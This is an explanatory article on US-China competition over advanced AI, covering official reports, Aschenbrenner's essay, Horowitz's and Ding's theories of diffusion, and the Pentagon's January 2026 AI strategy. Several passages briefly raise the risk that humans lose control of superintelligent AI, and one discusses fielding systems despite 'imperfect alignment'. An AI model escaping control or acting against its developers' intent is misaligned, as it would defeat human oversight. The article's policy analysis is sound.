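# Great-power competition over advanced AI and national security investment

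## What the claim says and where it came from

Great-power competition over AI is the rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, to build the most advanced AI and use it in their economies and armed forces. American officials of both parties treat this rivalry as a matter of national security. They cite it when they ask for defence money, restrict chip sales to China, and argue about whether to regulate AI companies at home.

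The Trump administration stated the idea briefly and officially in July 2025 in a policy document, America's AI Action Plan. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints the plan's introduction with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In that introduction, the administration wrote that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the standards the rest of the world follows and "reap broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem here means everything from chips and data centres to models and the applications that run on them. The White House web page for the *AI Action Plan* has the vaguer word "security" where the document has "military".

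People often repeat that sentence, or something close to it, as a single claim. It is better to take it as four:

1. The United States and China are competing to advance AI.
2. The side with more capable and better-used systems gains an edge in power.
3. This competition drives national security investment.
4. It also shapes which AI-enabled threats governments attend to.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. Two countries can invest heavily in the same technology without competing, just as both may build railways because each wants trains. China has had a national AI plan since 2017, but having a plan doesn't show what its government is trying to achieve. A real competition might produce no useful military advantage, or the advantage might exist while the investment is made for commercial reasons. The third claim can be right even if the first is wrong, because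 a government that mistakenly believes it is in a race will spend as if it were in one.

### What the four parts mean

A more capable AI system is one that can do more. For example, one country's best model might find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid, while the other country's best model, given the same code, cannot. Analysts call the most capable current general-purpose models frontier models. They usually measure a capability lead in months, meaning how long the other side needs to catch up. Much of that lead depends on compute, the computing power developers need to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

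AI can be "better used" without the model itself being better. Suppose two armies have the same model, but one army's mechanics use it every day to predict which truck parts will fail, while the other army is still testing it in a pilot project. The first army gets more out of AI. This spread into everyday work is usually called diffusion, and a country can be behind on models and ahead on diffusion. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, warns about this possibility. Chinese factories that deploy AI generate industrial data that outsiders do not have. Because openly available models need less compute to deploy well, that advantage depends less and less on access to the best chips. American controls could keep those chips from China without reducing the advantage.

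In the Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration said that America must both have the most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. It named slow adoption, especially inside large established organisations, as the bottleneck. Adoption is harder to measure than model performance. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the intelligence agencies usually look abroad while the Commerce Department looks at home, and that the government rarely combines the two views. The Plan told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare AI adoption across rival security establishments regularly. Until those comparisons are good, claims about who leads in using AI deserve more caution than claims about whose model scores higher on a test.

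The third claim turns on what counts as investment. It is a good deal wider than weapons, as the Action Plan's own contents show.

| Kind of investment | Example from the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Defence budgets | A virtual proving ground where the Pentagon can try out AI and autonomous systems |
| Research money | A programme, under the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding and controlling AI models |
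| Compute | Data centres secure enough for military and intelligence work |
| Testing bodies | Evaluation of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Trade controls | New export controls on components of chip-making machines |
| Biodefence | A rule that federally funded institutions use only DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers |

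The Plan recommends these actions but puts no dollar figure on any of them, and recommending an action does not fund it. The much larger sums that AI companies spend on their own data centres should be counted separately, unless a government pays for or directs the work.

The claim that rivalry *drives* this investment implies that an arms race is at least partly under way. In an arms race, each side builds up at least partly in response to the other. Some aspect of the spending must change because of what the rival did, or what officials believed it was doing, so high spending on both sides is not enough to establish an arms race.

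Arms races can start without any state wanting dominance. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, another feels less safe, and it responds in kind. A secure military data centre in Virginia might exist only to protect American secrets, but planners in Beijing cannot see what runs inside it and may prudently assume the worst. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. Each side therefore has trouble judging the other's strength and proving its own restraint.

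The fourth claim concerns government attention, which is always scarce. Rivalry might bring money and staff to threats that officials would otherwise neglect, or it might use up the money and staff those threats need. The Action Plan could support either reading. In it, the administration gave CAISI one security task that exists because of China, checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, and one that does not, testing frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological weapons.

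### How AI became a national security subject in Washington

Washington's fullest early case for treating AI as a strategic contest came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other commissioners included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

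NSCAI's *Final Report* starts from the premise that AI is the quintessential "dual-use" technology, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful or military uses. The commissioners reasoned that a system that perceives and acts faster than a person is an advantage in any field, so civilian progress is also military potential. They judged that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. People who quote this forecast tend to leave out the condition.

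The commissioners wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, non-defence research funding doubled every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, and American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* highlighted a proposed $40 billion for AI research, which the commissioners considered a "modest down payment". They also asked for tighter export controls and said that biosecurity must become a top-tier priority. They warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could cause a crisis to escalate by accident, and urged Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

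The Biden administration pursued the trade-control part of this programme especially vigorously. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022 and proposed worldwide rules on access to compute in January 2025. Its officials also spoke publicly about ethics, jobs and misinformation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage in which Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to keeping China from reaching advanced AI first. Nobody else can check the two reporters' summary of these talks, but it is consistent with the administration's policy.

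The language became much stronger in November 2024 with USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The report's first recommendation, out of 32, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. As part of this recommendation, the report called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain. DX is the highest priority in a system that lets the Pentagon move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

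Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. USCC's definition of AGI combines the two, describing systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are very different targets, and it would be hard to tell when a programme with both in its goal had succeeded. Commissioner Michael Kuiken gave the reasoning for pursuing AGI in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying that everyone seemed to be heading towards it and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

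That argument makes most sense if the race has a finish line. The race to the moon had one and ended in July 1969, whereas countries adopted electricity at different speeds and late starters caught up. How much a lead of a few months matters depends largely on which of these AI resembles. Those who see a finish line usually have in mind the "intelligence explosion" that Rendall and colleagues describe. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build a better one, progress accelerates, and the side in front may gain a permanent lead. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and manufacturing, which slows the leader down and gives others time.

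Official US statements have not been consistent about whether AI competition is a race with a finish line. In 2021 the NSCAI commissioners wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", though they also thought that early movers would gain significant advantages. In July 2025 the administration's Action Plan opened by saying that America must win the AI race just as it won the space race. President Trump has since put it more bluntly, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet most of the Plan after its introduction suits an open-ended competition. Much of it concerns power lines, building permits, training for electricians, and getting hospitals and government offices to use AI tools they can already buy.

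The Plan also changed how the United States pursues its lead. Janet Egan of CNAS contrasted Biden's reliance on restricting chips with Trump's effort to sell friendly countries the full range of American AI, from hardware to applications. The Plan keeps export controls on rivals, and tightens some of them, but it also counts foreign customers as part of the American lead. Her colleague Chilukuri saw a difficulty with this approach, because allies who already worry about depending on American cloud companies may dislike hearing that the aim is dominance.

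Since then, the Pentagon has issued its own AI strategy, in January 2026, and Congress's advisers have described a broader contest. The China commission's 2025 report paired AI with quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the commissioners expected the leader in those fields to control the encryption of the digital economy. A chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's bid to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights". The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlighted are defensive. One would require security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before sensitive users in the United States could adopt them. Another would make chip exporters certify that sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity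 that America needs.

The same month, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. It found that they were widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it. In this version of the contest, a country can have the best model in the world and still lose ground if its companies build their products on another country's models.

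### Three positions

Kuiken and the Action Plan argue that a lead in AI brings an advantage in power, so the United States must stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues think racing makes both sides less safe, whoever is in front, because it raises the chance of war and the chance that humans lose control of AI altogether. A third position is that people who benefit from the race exaggerate it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race is a political tool against regulation, and a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that a race needs two competitors trying to win, while the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. The second and third positions overlap, since Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. The disagreements are about what China is pursuing and how far behind it is,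 whether a lead in AI becomes a military advantage, how much of the spending is due to rivalry, and whether rivalry draws governments' attention towards or away from AI-enabled biological, cyber and other threats.

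## The case that an AI lead gives an edge in power

People who believe an AI lead brings power disagree about how. Some think the advantage comes from having the better model, because a country far enough ahead could invent faster than everyone else and its lead would keep growing. Others think it comes from using AI well, so the country with the best model could still lose to one that adapts its army and factories to AI faster. Both camps want the United States ahead of China, but they would spend money very differently.

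### From compute to a widening lead

The case that better models give a country an edge starts with chips. With more compute, a developer can train larger models, try out more ideas and serve more customers at once. Few people dispute this. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance, but it still counts compute as America's most significant advantage for now. Foreign Affairs put American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese firms' at around 10%.

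The best-known statement of the whole argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after working at OpenAI on how to control superhuman AI. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same chips. He thought that within a few years America's algorithms might help it as much as a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger.

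The next step is the intelligence explosion. A lab can hire only so many good researchers, but if a model could do their job, the lab could run as many copies of it as its chips allow. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI.

If AI speeds up AI research, a country's lead could widen even though the country behind speeds up too, because a gap of the same number of months would cover more progress. As a hypothetical example, suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and both double the capability of their models every year. A's models will always be about 1.4 times as capable as B's. Now suppose AI speeds up research so that A's first doubling takes twelve months, the next six months, then three months, then six weeks, and B goes through the same sequence six months later. A's models are still about 1.4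 times as capable as B's after twelve months, but they are twice as capable after eighteen months and nearly five times as capable after twenty-two and a half months.

Much therefore depends on whether the doublings get shorter. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the extra researchers may only keep the pace steady, and A stays 1.4 times ahead. The same could happen if research has to wait for chips, which even a million tireless researchers would need to run their experiments.

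### When a lead becomes decisive

"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead so large that nobody could stop its holder from dominating the world. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a state such an advantage over its rivals, and used the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

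He attributed the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. If superintelligence squeezed a century of military invention into less than ten years, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's.

The analogy leaves out that by 1991 the coalition had spent years manufacturing guided bombs, buying them in quantity and training crews to use them. Aschenbrenner answered that robots would build more robot factories, so production would speed up along with invention. He also argued that the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone deployed them widely, because they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking. The hacking answer matters more for the dispute with the better-use camp, because an army doesn't have to retrain its mechanics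 to switch off an enemy's radar.

Even if AI speeds up AI research, the leader gains a decisive advantage only if its rival is slow to copy it and has no effective countermeasure.

Aschenbrenner himself doubted that copying would be slow, so on his account the American lead depends on the security of a few companies. He wrote that the labs' poor security made it almost trivial for China to infiltrate them. A spy could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and China could then start its own intelligence explosion. The key algorithmic ideas would be even easier to steal, since one researcher could explain them to another in an hour-long call. He also thought Chinese engineers would have the practical know-how to use what was stolen, because they were already training large models themselves.

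Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest on countermeasures, where he was most confident. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a conventionally superior enemy by threatening retaliation. He thought superintelligence could remove that threat. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

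Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, starts from a different assumption. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, he argued that a country with secure second-strike forces, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike, can always retaliate, however fast the attack comes. He and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether those weapons can stay hidden. Because a faster attack still has to locate submarines, Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on large advances in detection. Those would have to work almost perfectly, since a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several cities. He offered reasons to think such advances possible but didn't estimate how likely they are. Horowitz thinks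 his own argument holds much less well for countries such as North Korea, whose forces may not survive a first strike.

A cruder countermeasure is also possible, which is to disable the leader's data centres. Aschenbrenner expected the country falling behind to have a strong incentive to do this before the gap became permanent. The leader would therefore have to protect its advantage during the months when everyone else could see it coming.

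Someone who accepts the whole argument will see a one-sided slowdown as a form of disarmament, because it gives the rival a lead. Aschenbrenner explained this view by comparing two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, but each kept thousands of weapons. If one side had cheated and built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating gained little. An agreement to hold no nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because a country that secretly built ten would be the only country with any. He thought limits on AI would resemble a total ban. If a few months' lead is decisive, a secret crash programme could be enough to win, and each side would expect the other to start one.

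He expected that developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems, which a country two years ahead could do without losing its lead but a country two months ahead could not. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation. In the better-model case, then, a lead is useful partly because it gives a country time to be cautious. Nothing in the argument guarantees, however, that a government that had worked so hard for a lead would use it that way.

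Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts for specific dates against events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Washington loosened export controls and made commercial deals where Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. This is a respectable record on the early steps of the argument, but it is no evidence about the last steps, on submarines and sabotage, because nobody has yet had the kind of lead Aschenbrenner describes.

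### The costs of changing an army

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the belief that the first country to AGI wins outright the "singularity delusion". In *The AI Trilemma*, a June 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, he set out the argument that the better model wins, which he said people at the AI company Anthropic hold especially strongly, and then rejected it. He objects that every company and ministry that wants to use a new model will argue over who is liable when it fails, whether customers have agreed to share their data, and how much supervision it needs. Mallaby doesn't believe that a smarter model will overcome these obstacles. He was more impressed by what he saw in China, where cameras and robots now inspect bullet trains that mechanics used to crawl underneath.

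Horowitz (2010) provided a theory for this kind of argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which he calls adoption-capacity theory. He argued that to benefit from a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

His favourite example is the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so they used carriers to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier could be a floating airfield with striking power of its own, and they changed naval warfare. Britain had both the ship and the idea first, but its navy was unwilling to demote the battleship and the admirals who had spent their careers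 on one. Wanting to change isn't enough either, since the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI, which he compared to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. Some uses are easy for a military to accept. Project Maven, an American programme that uses algorithms to sort through drone video, threatened nobody's status because no general had built a career on that work. But the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it without a pilot, and Horowitz blamed bureaucratic resistance. The theory therefore implies a problem for the United States, because the leading military has the most money to spend on AI but also the most people whose standing depends on the old way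 of doing things.

How long a country keeps the advantage of adopting a technology first depends on how fast others can follow. Railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted them, so no army kept a railway advantage for long. Stealth technology spreads slowly because only armed forces want it and it is expensive and difficult to develop. Horowitz thought AI could follow either pattern. If militaries mostly adapt commercial AI, the technology will spread fast and being first will bring little advantage. If the best military systems need secret research, or more compute than most countries can afford, the early leaders will stay ahead. This second case is close to the better-model camp's view, in which high training costs also protect the leader. But Horowitz also pointed out that an algorithm needs far less computing power to run than to train, which makes a finished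 one easy to pass on.

Horowitz limited the 2018 article to narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, because experts then disagreed about whether general AI was decades or centuries away. Frontier models are already much more general than the systems he had in mind, so his argument doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's. But it still applies to anything a military has to buy, trust and build into its plans.

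Another problem with the theory is that nobody can directly observe how ready an organisation is to change. When Horowitz tested his ideas on terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a stand-in for its flexibility, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, his critics replied that age was the wrong measure and that size would fit his theory better. The problem also applies to militaries. If analysts can recognise a flexible military only after it has adopted an innovation, the theory will explain past wars better than it predicts future ones. Horowitz conceded a similar risk of circular reasoning in arguments about military culture.

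### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and combine well with other inventions. He said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies have an effect only once people adopt them, and that the potential users of a general-purpose technology include nearly every sector. A small gain in efficiency across all of those sectors can outweigh a much larger gain in a single industry.

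Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain in productivity because American manufacturers in one industry after another adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. He opposes the view that countries rise by dominating a "leading sector", the new industry of the day. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists and a celebrated chemical industry, but the United States was the country that overtook Britain.

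Japan is Ding's test case because the two theories predict different outcomes there. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. If leading sectors determine economic power, it should have. Ding argues that Japan fell short because computers spread less widely through its economy, especially in services. American companies of all kinds adopted computers faster, and American universities produced large numbers of computer science graduates who could put them to use. The American productivity boom of the 1990s followed, and Japan's challenge faded. Ding calls broad training of the kind American universities provided "skill infrastructure". Britain's version in the first industrial revolution was the mechanics' institute, where working people attended lectures at night.

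Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Ding's book together in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, published in *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied. David Kang made the main objection to Ding's reading of Japan. He thinks the country was too small to match the American economy. Kang overstated America's population in the 1990s, giving 350 million when it was between 250 and 280 million, but his point still holds. Japan had about half as many people, so each of them would have had to produce about twice as much as an American for the two economies to be equal. That difference in population is enough to explain why Japan didn't catch up, without a theory of computers.

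Ding answered that he measures power by combining an economy's size with its efficiency, and that Japan came close to the United States on this measure. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85% of the American level, and its total GDP reached 71% of the American total. China's total GDP is now only about 65% of the American total.

Ding's two figures for Japan are inconsistent. With half of America's population and 85% of its income per person, Japan would have had an economy a little over 40% as large, not 71%. The higher number probably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong, while the income figure adjusts for prices. If so, Japan was rich but less of a rival than it looked, and much of Kang's objection still stands. Kang also blamed Japan's failure to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding didn't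 address this in his reply. The Japanese case is consistent with his theory but isn't enough on its own to establish it.

Ding makes fairly modest claims for the theory. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said that it explains how technology contributed to Britain's rise, if technology was what mattered, but doesn't explain everything about that rise. The book is also about economic leadership rather than military strength. He and a co-author had earlier applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021). Horowitz links the two more simply, saying that no country keeps a superior military for long without the economy to pay for it.

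Two more objections in *Asia Policy* bear directly on AI. Daniel Drezner argued that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody knows for certain which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that the benefits can take decades to arrive, far longer than any politician's career. Ding replied that researchers can make a reasonable guess from patents by counting how many fields have started to use a technology's vocabulary. He added that leaders can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge America's supply of AI engineers.

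Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI might differ from electricity because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. Ding left this question unanswered, and it may be the most important one. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. If a good enough AI system can write the software, train the staff and rearrange the paperwork, the country with the better model will soon make better use of AI too. If Mallaby is right that people will insist on checking and arguing at every step, having the better model and making better use of AI will remain separate advantages.

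### The Pentagon's memorandum of January 2026

American military policy now draws on both arguments. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, reports that the Pentagon issued three connected memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January 2026, and that Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech three days later. In the AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

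He repeatedly used the word "race", and once "arms race", but he said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, which implies that it has no finish line in sight. He told the military to build on the American lead in integrating AI, which is a claim about use. His list of American strengths covers both building AI and using it: compute, inventive companies, capital markets, and combat data from two decades of operations. The unclassified text never names China and refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy".

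At the centre of the strategy are seven Pace-Setting Projects.

| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by themselves, help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, to keep ahead of enemies who use AI |
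| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy becomes a weapon in hours rather than years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence that relies on changing pressure instead of fixed positions |
| GenAI.mil | Leading American models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | A standard way to build AI agents for office work |

The Pentagon leaves training frontier models to companies and concentrates on using them, so none of these projects would train one. Each project has one leader who reports progress every month, and each had six months to demonstrate something to the people who would use it. Hegseth also told every service and major command to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

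Much of the rest fits Horowitz's argument. Each service had to appoint a senior person to develop AI and fighting methods together. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI face a review of their funding. Offices that refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's chief AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth also wanted staff to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed from the start. The Royal Navy failed to do something similar with the aircraft carrier. These measures reflected a view that the Pentagon had been slow. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically made too little use of AI.

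The rule on new models connects the two arguments most clearly. Hegseth ordered that the armed forces get the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, the figure Mallaby gave in June, and China's military fields each new model at once. If the US military takes a year to do the same, American troops will be using models four months behind their opponents'. If it takes 30 days, they will keep seven months of the lead.

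Thirty days is also very little time to find out what a new model gets wrong. To save time, the memorandum sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael's office, which can waive any of the Pentagon's own rules but not laws passed by Congress. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting and hiring, where delays often serve no purpose, but it also includes testing, certification, and approval to run software on military networks. Commanders rely on those last procedures to learn whether a system works and whether an enemy can break into it.

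In the *Texas National Security Review* interview, Horowitz described a study he did with Lauren Kahn on automation bias, the habit of trusting a system more than its accuracy deserves. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and only those who knew more judged it well. Giving new models to three million people will put many of them in the group that trusts AI too much, at least at first. The part of the memorandum on talent is mostly about hiring technical specialists, which doesn't help a supply clerk or an intelligence analyst recognize when a model's answer is wrong.

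Hegseth's most quoted claim, under the heading "Speed Wins", is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he was accepting that the military will field systems that sometimes don't. But the memorandum never defines it, and the sentences on either side are about cycle times and deployment speed. Officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement among offices, so Hegseth may have meant only that nobody should wait for consensus. The ambiguity is itself troubling, since a programme manager could use the sentence to justify skipping a safety test as well as a meeting.

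On either reading, Hegseth asserted the comparison without estimating either risk. It is easiest to defend if the edge comes from having the better model, because a few months might then be decisive. It fits poorly with Ding's history. If the gains from a general-purpose technology take decades to arrive, six more weeks of testing would make almost no difference, while a scandal over a badly tested system could put people off AI for years. If the edge comes from how AI is used, the best defence is that enemies adapt, and Hegseth wanted updates to reach troops before an opponent could adjust to the last one. That is a sound reason to hurry with a drone's targeting software during a war, but a much weaker one for software that plans a campaign, where a mistake would do more harm and a month's delay would do less.

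Another order required the Pentagon's contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Hegseth wanted models free of company policies that limit lawful military applications. The order shows how much the Pentagon depends on private labs, since a government that buys its models from them has to bargain over how it may use them. The 30-day rule makes that bargaining harder for the Pentagon, because it can't easily stop buying from whichever company has the newest model.

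### What each case tells a government to buy

On the better-model view, a government should invest in a few very large projects and guard them closely. Aschenbrenner wanted the biggest data centres built on American soil, and he wanted the labs secured against spies within a year or two and working with the military and intelligence agencies. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, with the largest cluster needing 100 gigawatts, and he noted that China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The government would therefore need to invest in power stations too. The country must also keep some of its lead in reserve so that it can pause if the systems turn out to be hard to control.

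Using AI better requires a longer and less exciting list of investments, including engineering courses at ordinary universities and colleges, usable data, and software built so that one company's part can replace another's. Armed forces would need testers who can tell whether an AI system is reliable, and promotion rules that reward officers who understand both AI and fighting. Changing those rules takes little money but a lot of argument, which is one reason defence budgets reveal so little about adoption. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) describes an essay in which two analysts urged Washington to put practical applications first for similar reasons, pointing to China's steady progress in robotics.

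The lists conflict most over secrecy. Aschenbrenner called the controls on chip exports "a huge deal" and wanted much stricter protection for algorithms. Ding thinks policymakers are fixated on stopping leaks, and that the United States loses more engineering talent by keeping out Chinese students than the added secrecy is worth. A government could guard the few frontier labs and still leave its universities open, but the people who enforce security rules seldom make that distinction.

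Data centres appear on both lists, but training the most powerful model favours a few enormous sites, while wide use needs capacity spread around the country and, for an army, close to the troops. In the January memorandum Hegseth promised substantial investment in compute "from datacenters to the edge", meaning down to the equipment that soldiers carry, but did not say how much would go to either.

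## The case that racing makes both sides less safe

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race now so that it could be careful later. Rendall and colleagues share several of his assumptions, including that superintelligence might arrive quickly and might let one state dominate the rest. But they think racing is dangerous even for the country in front. A country that races may be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks but not the third.

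Two of the three authors made this argument at greater length a year earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). They define a country as racing when it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI first. Such a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. By this definition, a country can spend heavily on AI without racing. They argue purely from self-interest, so the argument is meant to persuade even an official who cares nothing for the other side's welfare.

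### Being overtaken

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and nobody can guarantee that it will be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, but add that it may feel it has to start if Washington keeps insisting that a race is under way. The United States would then have provoked a race it could lose.

Keeping a lead is also difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Aschenbrenner's worry that a rival state could steal a company's models. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Both methods make catching up cheaper than staying ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but probably couldn't dominate one at level 29.

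An intelligence explosion might open a gap that wide. Rendall and colleagues reply that such fast progress would make loss of control more likely, and a government that doesn't control its AI has no advantage to use. They also think an American monopoly on superintelligence could as easily help a dictator in the United States as restrain one abroad.

But critics of racing weaken this part of their case when they doubt that a decisive lead is possible. If nobody can get far enough ahead to dominate, being overtaken is a setback rather than a catastrophe. The warning is most persuasive to people who think one is possible, and they are also the people most likely to want a race.

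### Misjudging the other side

The argument that racing could lead to war starts from the difficulty of measuring a rival's AI capabilities. Outsiders can learn something from chip sales, building sites and electricity use, but they can't tell from these what a data centre is for or how good a country's algorithms are.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, suggest comparing countries' AI much as analysts compare air forces by generations of aircraft. They would add up a country's computing power and count its frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and overall. They call these measures notional and haven't yet calculated them for any country. Even a complete count wouldn't measure how well an army uses its models.

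Two governments looking at the same evidence could therefore each conclude that it would win. Rendall and colleagues add that one government might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its military networks. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks hidden intrusions could instead encourage restraint, because a general who suspects that the enemy is inside the system has less confidence that any complicated operation will work. This restraint depends on both sides being about equally vulnerable and both knowing it.

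Fearon's essay appears in a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors disagree about whether speed helps. Sarah Kreps argues that the dangerous time is the long wait before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else has. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster and more visible race would shorten the wait. Many crises escalate because governments misread each other, and once AGI arrives, it might help leaders foresee how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

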